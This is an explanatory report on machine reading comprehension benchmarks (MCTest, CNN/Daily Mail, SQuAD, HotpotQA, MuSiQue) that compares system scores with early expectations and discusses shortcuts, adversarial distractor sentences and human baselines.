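# Machine reading comprehension since 2016: test scores against early expectations

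## What a reading comprehension test is, and what counted as an expectation

Machine reading comprehension is the part of natural language processing in which a computer program receives a text and answers questions about it. The work goes back at least to 1972, when the computer scientist Eugene Charniak proposed a method for answering questions about children's stories. Researchers borrowed the format from schools, where teachers use it to check whether a pupil has understood a passage. Around 2016, some researchers, institutes and forecasters predicted when machines would pass such tests, or school and university exams that depend on reading. Several of those dates have now arrived, so readers can compare the predictions with the scores that systems later achieved.

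### Passage, question and answer

Dzendzik, Vogel and Foster (2021) surveyed 60 English datasets in *English Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* and found that each contained a passage, a question and an answer. The passage is the text that the question is about, and the system receives both together. *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019) describes the task as learning a function, A = F(C, Q), where C is the passage (the "context"), Q is the question and A is the correct answer. This minimal definition makes the passage an input, so a program that finds A without using C is not reading.

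Collections differ mainly in the form of the answer. *QA Dataset Explosion* (Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein, 2021) illustrates the formats with the sentence "Einstein was born in 1879". In an extractive test, the system must mark the part of the passage that answers "When was Einstein born?", which is "1879". In a multiple-choice test, it chooses between 1879 and 1880. In a free-text test, it writes the answer itself. In a gap-filling test, known in the field as a cloze test, it fills in the blank in "Einstein was born in ____" instead of answering a question.

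Each format involves a trade-off. Rogers and colleagues point out that with extractive questions, the test's makers only have to write the questions and can decide fairly easily what counts as correct. But the answer has to appear word for word in the passage, which makes it hard to ask about an author's intentions or anything the text leaves unsaid. A script can turn existing text into hundreds of thousands of gap-filling questions, but the test's makers then have little control over what it takes to fill each gap, and sometimes recognising a stock phrase is enough. Multiple-choice questions can test interpretation and are simple to mark, but test-takers can guess the answer. Free-text questions are closest to how people ordinarily ask things, but they are the hardest to mark because two correct answers may share hardly any words.

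### Turning answers into scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an agreed scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. For multiple choice the rule is simply the share of correct answers. For extractive answers Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, a benchmark of questions on Wikipedia paragraphs, used two measures that later benchmarks took over. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer once punctuation and articles ("a", "the") are gone. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words, whatever their order:

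precision = shared words ÷ words in the system's answer

recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer is "1889" and a system answers "in late 1889". One of the answer's three words is in the reference, so precision is 1/3. The answer includes the reference's only word, so recall is 1. F1 is 2 × 1/3 × 1 ÷ (4/3) = 0.5, or 50 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. Exact match is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the highest score counts, and the benchmark's score is the average over all questions.

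Neither measure takes meaning into account. If the system had given the wrong answer "before 1889", its F1 would have been 0.67, higher than for "in late 1889". People also lose marks over wording. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that their human answerers differed mostly over optional words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". That pair also has an F1 of 0.67, although neither reader misunderstood anything.

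To interpret a test score, readers need to know what guessing would score and roughly how high a score can go. Guessing scores 25% on a test with four options per question and close to zero on an extractive test, where Rajpurkar and colleagues got an exact match of 1.3% by choosing answers at random. For the upper end, researchers generally use a human baseline, the score that a particular group of people reached on the same questions. In the survey by Dzendzik and colleagues, these baselines range from 60% to 100% among the multiple-choice collections alone. Some of that spread comes from the difficulty of the questions and some from who the people were and how hard they tried.

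The makers of a benchmark usually divide its questions into three sets before anyone builds a system. Developers train the system on the training set, adjust it on a smaller development set, and run it on the test set only to obtain the score they report. If test questions or answers get into the training data, which is called contamination, the system may have memorized the answers it gets right. In 2015 a developer could rule out contamination by keeping the training and test files separate. That became much harder with language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict missing or following words in large amounts of text, much of it from the web.

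The OECD's *Evolution of human skills versus AI capabilities* (2023) describes the usual method for training language models. Developers first train the model on unlabelled text, from which it learns general patterns of language and the meanings of words. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of one task, such as a benchmark's training set. The OECD credits this method with the surge in language processing that followed. It names ELMo, GPT and BERT as the start of that surge, and all three date from 2018, so nobody making a forecast in 2016 had seen them.

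### MCTest and the limits of word matching

The tests forecasters could see in 2016 were much more modest. For *MCTest*, the Microsoft researchers Richardson, Burges and Renshaw (2013) paid online workers to write 660 short stories, each with four multiple-choice questions. The writers could use only about 8,000 words that a seven-year-old is likely to know. The stories had to be fiction, so that the answers would typically be found only in the text. At least two of the four questions had to depend on more than one sentence, which the researchers hoped would defeat programs that only match words.

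One of the stories is about James, a turtle who misbehaves in town. A program can find out what James pulled off the shelves in the grocery store using only the sentence that contains "grocery store", "shelves" and "pudding". It also needs the next sentence and the order of events to find out where he went afterward.

Richardson and colleagues tried a program that only matched words. For each of the four options, it pooled the words of the question and the option, slid a window along the story and recorded the best overlap, giving rare words more weight. It then subtracted a penalty if the question's words and the option's were far apart in the story. The program scored about 58% on the larger of the two sets, which has 500 stories. Human raters scored between 95% and 98%, after Richardson and colleagues removed the 4% of raters who answered fewer than 80% of questions correctly.

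Three years of work closed only part of the gap. Microsoft's results page, *Machine Comprehension Test (MCTest)*, lists 71.00% as the best score on the 500 stories up to 2016. Little of that score required anything more sophisticated than matching words. In *A Strong Lexical Matching Method for the Machine Comprehension Test*, Smith, Greco and colleagues (2015) refined the word-matching program, added an existing tool that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and reached 65.96%, roughly level with that year's machine-learning systems. The program scored 81% on "why" questions, but only 48% on questions with numbers and 34% on questions with a negation ("What did James not eat for dinner?"). The test set had only 29 negation questions, so the 34% is a rough figure. Still, a program that counts overlapping words has no obvious way of handling "not", and Smith and colleagues had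 already given theirs a special rule for it.

### CNN/Daily Mail, and how little reading it took

For researchers who wanted to train neural networks, the more basic problem with MCTest was that it was too small. *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues, 2015) described a way to make questions from news articles automatically. The CNN and Daily Mail websites summarise each article in a few bullet points. The team, from Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, removed one name from a bullet point and had the system work out the missing name from the article. About 300,000 articles gave them over a million questions without paying anyone to write them.

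Hermann and colleagues saw that a program could answer some questions without reading the article. Any program that has counted word sequences in the Daily Mail will fill in "cancer" in the headline "The hi-tech bra that helps you beat breast X". Word patterns like this are shortcuts, meaning that they yield correct answers without the reading the test was meant to require. Hermann and colleagues therefore replaced every name with an arbitrary marker and reshuffled the markers each time a question came up. "Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson" became a question about "ent212", and a reader who had followed the story in the news lost the advantage. They wrote that, with this change, performance on the two sets "truly measures reading comprehension capability".

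Their best neural networks, which weighted each word of the article by its relevance to the question, scored 63.8% on the CNN questions and 69.0% on the Daily Mail ones. A CNN article contains about 25 names, so guessing at random would be right about 4% of the time, but always choosing the most frequent name in the article scored 33.2%.

A year later Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, sorted 100 of the CNN questions by hand according to what it took to answer them. They also recorded how their own neural network did on each kind.

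| What the question required | Questions | Correct answers by the network |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the same words around a name in the article | 13 | 13 |
| Recognising one sentence that paraphrases the question | 41 | 39 |
| Following a partial clue, such as a shared word or concept | 19 | 17 |
| Combining several sentences | 2 | 1 |
| Not answerable, because the software had mislabelled names | 8 | 3 |
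| Ambiguous, or too hard for a person | 17 | 1 |

Hermann and colleagues had believed that answering most of their questions required several sentences of the text, but Chen and colleagues found that only two in a hundred did. No one could fairly be expected to answer a quarter of the questions in the sample, so the highest realistic score was about 75%, give or take some lucky guesses. Chen's network, a simplified version of one of Hermann's, had already reached about that level, scoring 73.6% on CNN and 76.6% on Daily Mail. Even a conventional program that used eight hand-picked kinds of clue, such as how often a name occurs and which words are next to it, scored 67.9% on CNN, more than any network in Hermann's paper.

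One hundred questions is a small sample, and the three Stanford researchers did the sorting themselves. By the ordinary margin of error, the unanswerable share of the whole CNN set could be anywhere between about 17% and 35%. But that margin is far too small for a category with two questions in the sample to be a majority of the full set. Rudolf Kadlec and his colleagues, who had a competing system, agreed with the Stanford assessment. In *Text Understanding with the Attention Sum Reader Network* (2016), they wrote that their own combined models might be very near the highest accuracy achievable. The benchmark was close to saturation, the point at which top scores are so near the maximum that they no longer separate one system from another, even though the systems mostly located one relevant sentence. Anonymising the names had blocked the use of background knowledge, as the benchmark's inventors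 intended, but it had not made the questions require deeper comprehension.

### Exams for people

Researchers made MCTest and CNN/Daily Mail to test machines, but several of the best-known expectations concern school and university exams. Exam writers want to tell stronger candidates from weaker ones, and can take for granted much that a machine may lack. Richardson and colleagues considered existing standardised tests but decided against them because they needed a large supply of varied, copyright-free questions. Rogers and colleagues argue that questions written to test human readers are probably not ideal for testing models, especially when a large training set lets a system find subtle patterns in the questions that have nothing to do with the passage. Exams have the advantages that their marks mean something to people outside the field, and that their writers did not choose questions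 to suit what programs of the day could handle.

Exams also mix two abilities that research benchmarks try to keep apart. *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) lists reading comprehension, where the system works from a designated passage, separately from knowledge question answering. With the real names left in, anyone who remembered the news could answer the Clarkson question without reading the passage. A science exam for schoolchildren requires facts that are not on the page, while a language exam may supply everything in the passage. A system's total mark across such exams therefore does not separate reading from memory.

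### Forecasts, targets and baselines

In this report, an expectation is any earlier statement that can be compared with results. The most useful kind is a dated forecast, in which a person or panel names a year or gives the probability that something will happen by a certain year. Such a forecast can turn out too early or too late, but that judgment depends largely on which test the forecasters had in mind and what score they would have accepted as a pass.

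A project's target is a looser kind of expectation than a forecast. A team in Japan, for example, announced that it would try to build a program that could pass the University of Tokyo's entrance exam. People choose such targets partly because they are hard and attract attention, so a missed target is weaker evidence of a wrong belief than a missed forecast.

Most benchmarks come with only a human baseline, which researchers then treat as the goal. Dzendzik and colleagues, for example, count a dataset as "solved" once a system exceeds the human score reported by the dataset's creators. This kind of goal has no date, and it depends on which people took the test. They give a human score of 95.3% for MCTest and still listed it as unsolved in 2021, eight years after its release.

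## SQuAD: questions on Wikipedia paragraphs

By mid-2016, the carefully written reading test MCTest was too small for training neural networks, and systems had little room left to improve on the very large CNN/Daily Mail test. Rajpurkar and colleagues at Stanford University wanted a large test written by people, so they paid online workers to write over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They called it the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD. Within two years, Microsoft and Alibaba announced that their programs matched or beat people on it.

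### Writing the questions

The team drew 536 articles at random from the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles with the highest PageRank, a measure of how heavily other pages link to a page. After removing pictures, tables and paragraphs under 500 characters, they had 23,215 paragraphs. Workers in the United States and Canada, paid $9 an hour, spent about four minutes on each paragraph, writing up to five questions and highlighting the answers in the text. The team asked for hard questions in the workers' own words and disabled copying from the paragraph, because a question that repeats the paragraph's wording gives away where the answer is.

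In one paragraph, for example, precipitation "falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". A reader has to understand that "under" introduces a cause here rather than a place.

Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled 192 questions by hand according to what answering them required, and some questions fell into several categories. In 64%, the grammar of the question differed from that of the sentence containing the answer, and in 33%, a synonym linked the question to that sentence. Only 14% needed more than one sentence, including cases where the reader only has to work out what "they" refers to. That is still more than the two in a hundred that Chen and colleagues found in the CNN questions. In 6%, the question was ambiguous or the team disagreed with the worker's answer.

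The team divided the questions by article, with 80% of the articles for training and 10% each for development and testing. Stanford University never published the test questions. Competitors sent in their programs, and Stanford ran them and posted the scores on a public leaderboard.

### How the human score came about

For the development and test sets, the team collected at least two further answers to every question. Workers saw the paragraphs and the questions and marked the shortest phrase that answered each one, at a suggested pace of five questions in two minutes. To estimate human performance, the team scored the second answer to each question against the others, as it would score a system's answer. On the test set, these second answers had an exact match of 77.0% and an F1 of 86.8.

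The human score measures how closely one paid worker's answer to each question, given in about 24 seconds, matched the words chosen by two or more others. It also varied considerably. The same method gave an F1 of 90.5 on the development set. On version 1.1, the release that competitors used, the leaderboard lists a human exact match of 82.3% and an F1 of 91.2. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a similar set of questions on news articles, used a different method and reports a human F1 of only 80.7 on SQuAD. Had that been the official figure, an IBM entry would have beaten the human score in January 2017.

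### The first systems: 20 and 51

As a simple baseline, the team adapted the word-matching program from MCTest. Its F1 on SQuAD was about 20. On MCTest it had only four options, but in SQuAD any phrase in the paragraph could be the answer.

The team's own system used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted clues. An existing grammar tool first divided the paragraph into phrases, and each phrase became a candidate answer. The system described each candidate by features such as its length, its part of speech, the rare words its sentence shares with the question, and the grammatical path from a shared word to the candidate. Training gave each of 180 million features a weight, and the system chose the candidate with the highest total. It reached an F1 of 51.0 and an exact match of 40.4%.

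The program picked the right sentence 79% of the time, so most of the difficulty lay in finding the right words inside the sentence. It did best on dates, with an F1 of 72 against 94 for humans, because a paragraph usually contains few dates. It did worst on verb phrases, with 31 against 82 for humans. The program's score also fell as the grammar of the question differed more from that of the answer sentence, while the human score stayed level. Rajpurkar and colleagues suggested that this kind of decline could help show whether a system was generalising in the right way.

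The SQuAD paper reported that another team's neural network had already more than halved the gap between the paper's own system and the human score. It predicted that "the remaining gap will be harder to close" but gave no date.

### Attention between question and passage

The networks that followed did not need people to choose the clues. Most relied on attention, a calculation that sets how much each word counts when the network processes another word. One example is BiDAF (Bidirectional Attention Flow), which Minjoon Seo and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington entered in November 2016.

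BiDAF first turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses have similar vectors. A recurrent network, which processes words in order, then adjusts each vector to the words around it, producing *h*(t) for passage word t and *u*(j) for question word j. The network computes a similarity score s(t, j) for every pair of a passage word and a question word, using weights learned in training. It uses these scores to compute attention in both directions, from passage to question and from question to passage.

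In the first direction, each passage word receives a summary of the question. The network converts the word's scores into weights that add up to 1:

a(t, j) = exp(s(t, j)) ÷ Σₖ exp(s(t, k))

It then averages the question vectors *u*(j) with these weights. Suppose the passage word is "falls", the question is "What causes precipitation to fall?", and the scores for the five question words are 0, 1, 1, 0 and 3. The weights are about 4%, 10%, 10%, 4% and 73%, so the summary attached to "falls" consists mostly of the vector for "fall".

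In the second direction, the network takes each passage word's highest score and converts these scores into weights across the passage, which it uses to form one summary where the words closest to the question count most. Another recurrent network combines everything and produces two probabilities for each passage word, one that the answer starts there and one that it ends there. The system's answer is the stretch of text with the highest product of its first word's start probability and its last word's end probability.

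BiDAF scored an F1 of 77.3, against 51.0 for logistic regression. An ensemble, which combines the predictions of several separately trained copies, reached 81.5 in February 2017. The network still gave higher similarity scores to passage words that resembled words in the question, although it had no list of grammatical paths and no phrases marked in advance.

### Jia and Liang's added sentences

That raised the suspicion that the networks were mainly finding text that resembled the question. Jia and Liang tested this in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) by adding to the end of each paragraph a sentence that looked like an answer to the question but was not one. One question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph named John Elway. When they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV," the BiDAF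 ensemble changed its answer from "John Elway" to "Jeff Dean".

A program drafted these sentences in three steps:

1. It changed the question so that a sentence built from it could not answer the original. It replaced nouns and adjectives with opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
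2. It took a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list, in this case "Central Park".
3. It used about 50 grammatical rules to turn the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."

Five online workers then each corrected the grammar, and three others threw out any version that was still ungrammatical or that conflicted with the right answer. If several versions remained, Jia and Liang tried all of them on the system and kept the one that produced the worst answer.

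They ran the test on sixteen published systems, including BiDAF and the original logistic regression, using 1,000 development questions. Average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4, and every system lost at least 27 points. In the four systems they examined most closely, 96.6% of the new wrong answers were taken from the added sentence.

People did much better, although their F1 also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5. (The 92.6 is higher than the official human score because three workers answered each question and the majority answer counted.) Much of the drop came from the procedure, which counted only the worst result for each question. If five groups of people answer the same question, at least one group may well slip. Jia and Liang therefore also ran a version with one randomly chosen sentence per paragraph, on which people scored 89.2 and the sixteen systems averaged 46.6.

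Jia and Liang checked 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures by hand and found only one in which the added sentence really did answer the question. They also tried adding ten words with no grammar, which a search program picked to mislead a particular system. This lowered the average F1 across four systems from 75.7 to 6.7.

They then retrained BiDAF on paragraphs that already had misleading sentences, and its F1 on the test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they moved the misleading sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained system scored 39.2, hardly better than the original's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers.

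Few Wikipedia paragraphs end with a distracting sentence like the one about Jeff Dean's jersey, so the original scores remain a fair measure of how these systems did on ordinary paragraphs. But the experiment shows that a system with an F1 of 75 may not have checked whether its answer fits the question. In most SQuAD paragraphs, no other sentence is easily mistaken for the right one, so a system can do well without checking.

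### January 2018: 82.65 and 82.44 against 82.30

Scores on the ordinary paragraphs kept rising. According to Microsoft's description in GeekWire, its R-Net also starts by matching the passage with the question, then matches the passage with itself so that each word's vector can include evidence from elsewhere in the text. The dated entries on the version 1.1 leaderboard show how quickly such networks approached the human score.

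| Date of entry | System | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 August 2016 | Match-LSTM, Singapore Management University | 60.47 | 70.70 |
| 28 November 2016 | BiDAF | 67.97 | 77.32 |
| 22 February 2017 | BiDAF (ensemble) | 73.74 | 81.53 |
| 25 July 2017 | Interactive AoA Reader (ensemble), HIT and iFLYTEK | 77.85 | 85.30 |
| 17 December 2017 | R-Net (ensemble), Microsoft | 82.14 | 88.13 |
| 3 January 2018 | R-Net+ (ensemble), Microsoft | 82.65 | 88.49 |
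| 5 January 2018 | SLQA+ (ensemble), Alibaba | 82.44 | 88.61 |
| | Human score | 82.30 | 91.22 |

Both companies announced the result in mid-January. Microsoft claimed in its headline that its program could answer questions about a document "as well as a human". Luo Si, Alibaba's chief scientist for language processing, made a stronger claim in *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, on the company's news site Alizila, calling the result the milestone "where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension". Press headlines omitted the remaining context, as in SiliconANGLE's *Thanks to Alibaba and Microsoft, AI can now beat humans at reading* (2018) and Fox Business' *Microsoft Created AI That Reads Just as Well as Humans*.

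Accounts differ on whether Microsoft or Alibaba came first. On the leaderboard, Microsoft's entry is dated two days before Alibaba's, but SiliconANGLE reported that Alibaba was a day ahead, and Alizila dated Alibaba's score to 11 January.

The test set has 9,533 questions, so Alibaba's lead over the human score amounts to about 13 questions and Microsoft's to about 33. The usual margin of error for a score near 82% on that many questions is about 0.8 points either way, more than twice the larger lead. Both systems were ahead only on exact match and were still more than 2.5 points behind the human score on F1.

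The difference between exact match and F1 matters because people lost many of their exact-match points over optional words. Calculated from the published scores, the average F1 of answers that were not an exact match was about 50 for people and about 34 for R-Net+. The system's misses were more likely to have no overlap with a reference answer. The systems had also trained on more than 87,000 examples of how SQuAD's workers trim their answers, which helps with exact match but has little to do with understanding the paragraph.

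Researchers objected at once. Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in The Next Web, warned of "grossly misleading reports" and said the test showed that machines could highlight relevant passages in a text. Yoav Goldberg, a language-processing specialist at Bar-Ilan University, pointed out that SQuAD's makers had measured the human score to check the quality of the questions rather than to find out how well people can read. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* similarly pointed out that nobody had staged a contest against top human readers, as people had in chess.

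SQuAD's creators largely agreed with the critics. Percy Liang explained that a program asked when someone was born can use the word "when" as a cue to look for a date, and that even elementary school tests are harder because they include questions about why a character did something. Pranav Rajpurkar defended the achievement with a narrower claim. Before SQuAD, he said, nobody could have said for certain that computers would ever match people even on factual questions about Wikipedia. His claim seems the fairer description of what happened in January 2018, when programs matched hurried paid workers at marking short factual answers, on one of two measures, in paragraphs that always contained the answer.

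### SQuAD 2.0: questions without an answer

When every paragraph is guaranteed to contain the answer, a system only has to pick the most likely phrase and never has to decide whether that phrase is good enough. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) then removed this guarantee by adding 53,775 questions that the paragraphs do not answer, and released the combined set as SQuAD 2.0.

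Online workers wrote the new questions while looking at the original ones. Each question had to be about something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain something that looked like an answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty that prohibited the hunting of right and gray whales, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The paragraph never names the treaty, so the question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" has no answer there, but a careless reader might choose the Act.

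The team inspected 100 of these questions. In 21 the worker had swapped a name, number or date, in 20 the worker had used an opposite ("decline" where the text describes a spread), and in 9 the worker had added or removed a negation. In another 24 the worker had asked for something the paragraph does not establish, such as who discovered the plague bacterium when the text only says who identified it as the cause of the Black Death. Seven could in fact be answered from the paragraph, so even a perfect reader would lose some marks.

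A system scores 1 on an unanswerable question if it declines to answer and 0 if it gives any answer. Just under half of the test questions are unanswerable, so a program that always declined would have an F1 of 48.9. The best of the three systems the team tried, a network with attention and ELMo, scored 66.3. The same design had scored 85.8 on version 1.1. About half of the wrong answers that systems and people gave to unanswerable questions were exactly the tempting phrases the workers had planted.

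This time the team measured the human score more carefully. They collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and took the majority answer, which gave an F1 of 89.5. They said the human score for version 1.1, which was based on one person's answer, was probably too low. Passing the human score on SQuAD 2.0 would therefore be a stronger result than passing it on version 1.1 had been in January 2018. That June, the best system was 23 points below the human score on SQuAD 2.0.

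### BERT and the end of the contest

It took less than ten months. The change came from pretraining, the first round of training on unlabelled text. According to Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?*, researchers had pretrained only the first layer of earlier systems, the vectors for single words, until several groups began pretraining entire networks in early 2018. In October, Google introduced BERT, which it trained to fill in hidden words in books and English Wikipedia.

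To use BERT on SQuAD, Google joined the question and the paragraph into one sequence, with a marker between them. Each of the network's many layers updates every word's vector with a weighted mix of the vectors for all the other words in the question and paragraph. BERT therefore compares the two in every layer, whereas BiDAF compared them at one stage. BERT also starts with what it learned about language before training on SQuAD.

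The last step is simple. Let *T*(i) be the final vector for word i. Fine-tuning adds two new vectors, *S* for starts and *E* for ends, and adjusts the rest of the network along with them. The score of an answer that runs from word i to word j is

score(i, j) = *S* · *T*(i) + *E* · *T*(j), where j is not before i

Each dot product multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Suppose the words "falls", "under" and "gravity" have start scores of 1, 2 and 6 and end scores of 0, 1 and 7. Then "gravity" alone scores 6 + 7 = 13 and "under gravity" scores 2 + 7 = 9, so the answer is "gravity". For SQuAD 2.0, Google used a marker at the beginning of the sequence to stand for "no answer". The system gives an answer only if its best phrase outscores this marker by a margin that the developers chose using the development questions.

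BiDAF had also chosen a start and an end, so the gain came mainly from the vectors that went into this step. A single BERT network entered the version 1.1 leaderboard on 5 October 2018 with an F1 of 91.8, and an ensemble entered with 93.2. Nine days earlier, Microsoft's nlnet ensemble had become the first to pass the human F1 of 91.2. The first part of the gap had closed within a few months of SQuAD's release. Rajpurkar and colleagues were right that the second part would be harder to close, but it took only 25 months, counted from the August 2016 entry.

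The effect of pretraining was easier to see on SQuAD 2.0. The best F1 before BERT was 77.1, in September 2018. Google's first BERT entry scored 83.1 in November. On 20 March 2019 an ensemble built on BERT, from the Chinese laboratory of HIT and iFLYTEK, passed both human scores, with an exact match of 87.1% and an F1 of 89.47 against 89.45 for humans. That F1 lead equals about two questions, but this time scores kept rising, and the best F1 had reached 93.2 by June 2021.

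BERT's pretraining data probably included many of SQuAD's paragraphs, because they come from Wikipedia. It did not include the hidden test questions, so this is a much milder problem than contamination with answers. A more serious doubt is whether the skill carries over to other questions. Amazon researchers Sen and Saffari tested BERT-based systems on five question-answering datasets, using unfamiliar questions, missing or incorrect information, and reworded questions. They concluded that models had reached "superhuman" scores on datasets such as SQuAD but did not yet outperform people at answering questions in general.

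The highest score on version 1.1, an F1 of 95.7, dates from July 2021. SQuAD's makers had found about 6% of their sample ambiguous or disputed, so there was little left to gain. By 2021, researchers had written question sets meant to require more reasoning, including HotpotQA and DROP. As of May 2024, the newest entry on Stanford University's leaderboard was from September 2023. The software index Ecosyste.ms shows that nobody changed the leaderboard's code between October 2023 and March 2025, so SQuAD was by then dormant as a contest.

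SQuAD's questions have also been used to test whether language models recognise the limits of their own knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) collected 1,032 unanswerable questions from sites such as Quora and mixed them with answerable ones, some of which came from SQuAD.

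## HotpotQA and DROP: questions meant to require reasoning

Jia and Liang's misleading sentences showed that a system could do well on SQuAD by finding text that resembled the question. Yang, Qi and colleagues pointed out in *HotpotQA* (2018) that a program can answer most SQuAD questions by matching each one with a single sentence of the paragraph. Researchers therefore began to write questions that no single sentence answers. HotpotQA's questions require facts from two articles, while those in DROP, released in 2019, require counting, comparing or adding. Their designers hoped that answering these questions would require a program to understand more of the text.

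### Two linked articles

Yang and colleagues chose pairs of Wikipedia articles in which the first paragraph of one linked to the other, because the subjects of such articles are usually related. They showed online workers the first paragraph of each article and asked them to write a question that required both paragraphs to answer. In an earlier trial, workers had received arbitrary sets of paragraphs and could find nothing sensible to ask about most of them.

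One pair consisted of a college basketball tournament, the 2015 Diamond Head Classic, and the player Buddy Hield. The question was "Which team does the player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP play for?" Answering it takes two steps, which researchers call hops:

1. The tournament's paragraph names Hield as the most valuable player.
2. Hield's paragraph gives his team, the Sacramento Kings.

Most of the question's words are in the tournament's paragraph, but the answer is in the other one, and only Hield's name connects them.

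About a quarter of the questions compared two subjects of the same kind, such as two rock bands. But anyone who knows that Iron Maiden is British can answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" without looking up AC/DC. The team therefore also asked workers for yes-or-no questions, such as whether the two bands come from the same country.

HotpotQA has 112,779 questions. In the main version of the test, a system receives ten paragraphs, two that the question's writer saw and eight that a search program picked because they share words with the question. The team kept the test hard by leaving out every question that its network had answered correctly with high confidence. That network, which resembled the best SQuAD systems of the time, scored an F1 of 59.0 on the remaining questions. People scored 91.4 on a sample of 1,000 questions.

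### One paragraph at a time

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested whether a system needed both paragraphs to answer a question. They built a system from BERT that read the question with each of the ten paragraphs separately, so it could not combine information from them. For each paragraph, it produced a possible answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. It then returned the answer from the paragraph with the lowest no-answer score.

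This system reached an F1 of 67.1 on the development questions. The best system on the public leaderboard at the time had 69.8 on the test questions.

For example, one question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo protects. The reader is meant to learn that the reserve protects the bonobo, then find the bonobo's former name, "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a program can find the answer without using the information about the reserve. The question about Hield would have the same weakness if no other paragraph mentioned a player and his team.

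People could take the same shortcut. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 linked questions. Students who saw all ten paragraphs scored an F1 of 87.4. Others, who did not see the paragraph needed for the first step, still scored 82.1. The researchers then sorted 100 linked questions by what a reader needed to answer them.

| What the reader needed | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both paragraphs | 27 |
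| One paragraph, because the others offered no answer of the right kind | 35 |
| One paragraph, because part of the question already identified the answer | 26 |
| One paragraph, because the question asked for a single fact | 8 |
| Wrong or ambiguous reference answer | 4 |

Yang and colleagues had checked 100 of their own questions and judged that only about 6% needed just one paragraph. Their findings differ from Min and colleagues' partly because their sample included comparisons, and the single-paragraph system did little better than chance on comparisons that clearly needed both paragraphs. The larger reason is probably that Min and colleagues also considered the eight extra paragraphs, since a question worded in two steps can still have only one plausible answer among the paragraphs supplied.

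Min and colleagues' system could often answer questions without most of their wording. Its F1 fell only to 52.1 when they cut each question down to five words, starting from "who", "what" or a similar word.

Some of the leading systems may well have combined paragraphs as intended rather than taking the shortcut. Their scores could not establish this, because a system that could not combine paragraphs scored almost as high.

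Min and colleagues tried to remedy the problem by replacing the original eight extra paragraphs with those most likely to mislead their system, and its F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8. After they retrained it on paragraphs chosen in the same way, its F1 recovered to 60.1, much as BiDAF had recovered after training on misleading sentences. Adding many more paragraphs did not solve the problem either. The original system still scored 53.1 when the two right paragraphs were among 500 others.

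### MuSiQue and the missing first step

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) changed how the questions were made by joining single-step questions from five existing collections, including SQuAD, when the answer to one appeared in the next. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) became "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

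Before joining two questions, the team removed the first answer from the second question, leaving "Who succeeded ____?", and gave this to trained networks along with ten paragraphs. The team discarded the question if the networks could still find the answer, and kept only 26.5% of second questions. It also discarded first questions that networks could answer without any paragraph. Online workers then rewrote the remaining chains as 24,814 questions in natural English, with two, three or four steps. Each comes with 20 paragraphs, and the misleading ones contain answers to other questions in the pool.

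Trivedi and colleagues explain the purpose of the filter with a simple calculation. Suppose that a system gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and that it can get the last step right without the earlier ones with probability *r*. For a question with *k* steps, its chances of success are at most

*p*^*k* if it works through every step

*r* if it goes straight to the last step

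With *p* = 0.9 and four steps, a system that works through all of them succeeds about 66% of the time. If *r* is 0.7, the system does better by skipping the first three. A test rewards reasoning only if *r* is smaller than *p*^*k*, and the filter is meant to make *r* small.

It largely worked. With training sets of equal size, a single-paragraph system scored 64.8 on HotpotQA and 32.0 on MuSiQue. The best full system scored 49.8 on MuSiQue's development questions, against 78.0 for people. That system split each question into steps and answered them in turn, and its F1 fell from 57.9 on two-step questions to 28.1 on four-step ones, in line with the calculation. A network that processed the whole question at once scored about 42 regardless of the number of steps, so it may still have been skipping some.

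Because the team had filtered the questions with networks similar to BERT, the test might have been hard only for networks of that type. An older recurrent network did even worse, however, with 13.6. The lower human score is a more serious reservation. The same workers, answering under the same rules, scored 84.5 on HotpotQA, so MuSiQue's questions are also somewhat harder or less clear for people. (The 84.5 is itself below the 91.4 that Yang and colleagues reported, because the two teams measured human performance differently.)

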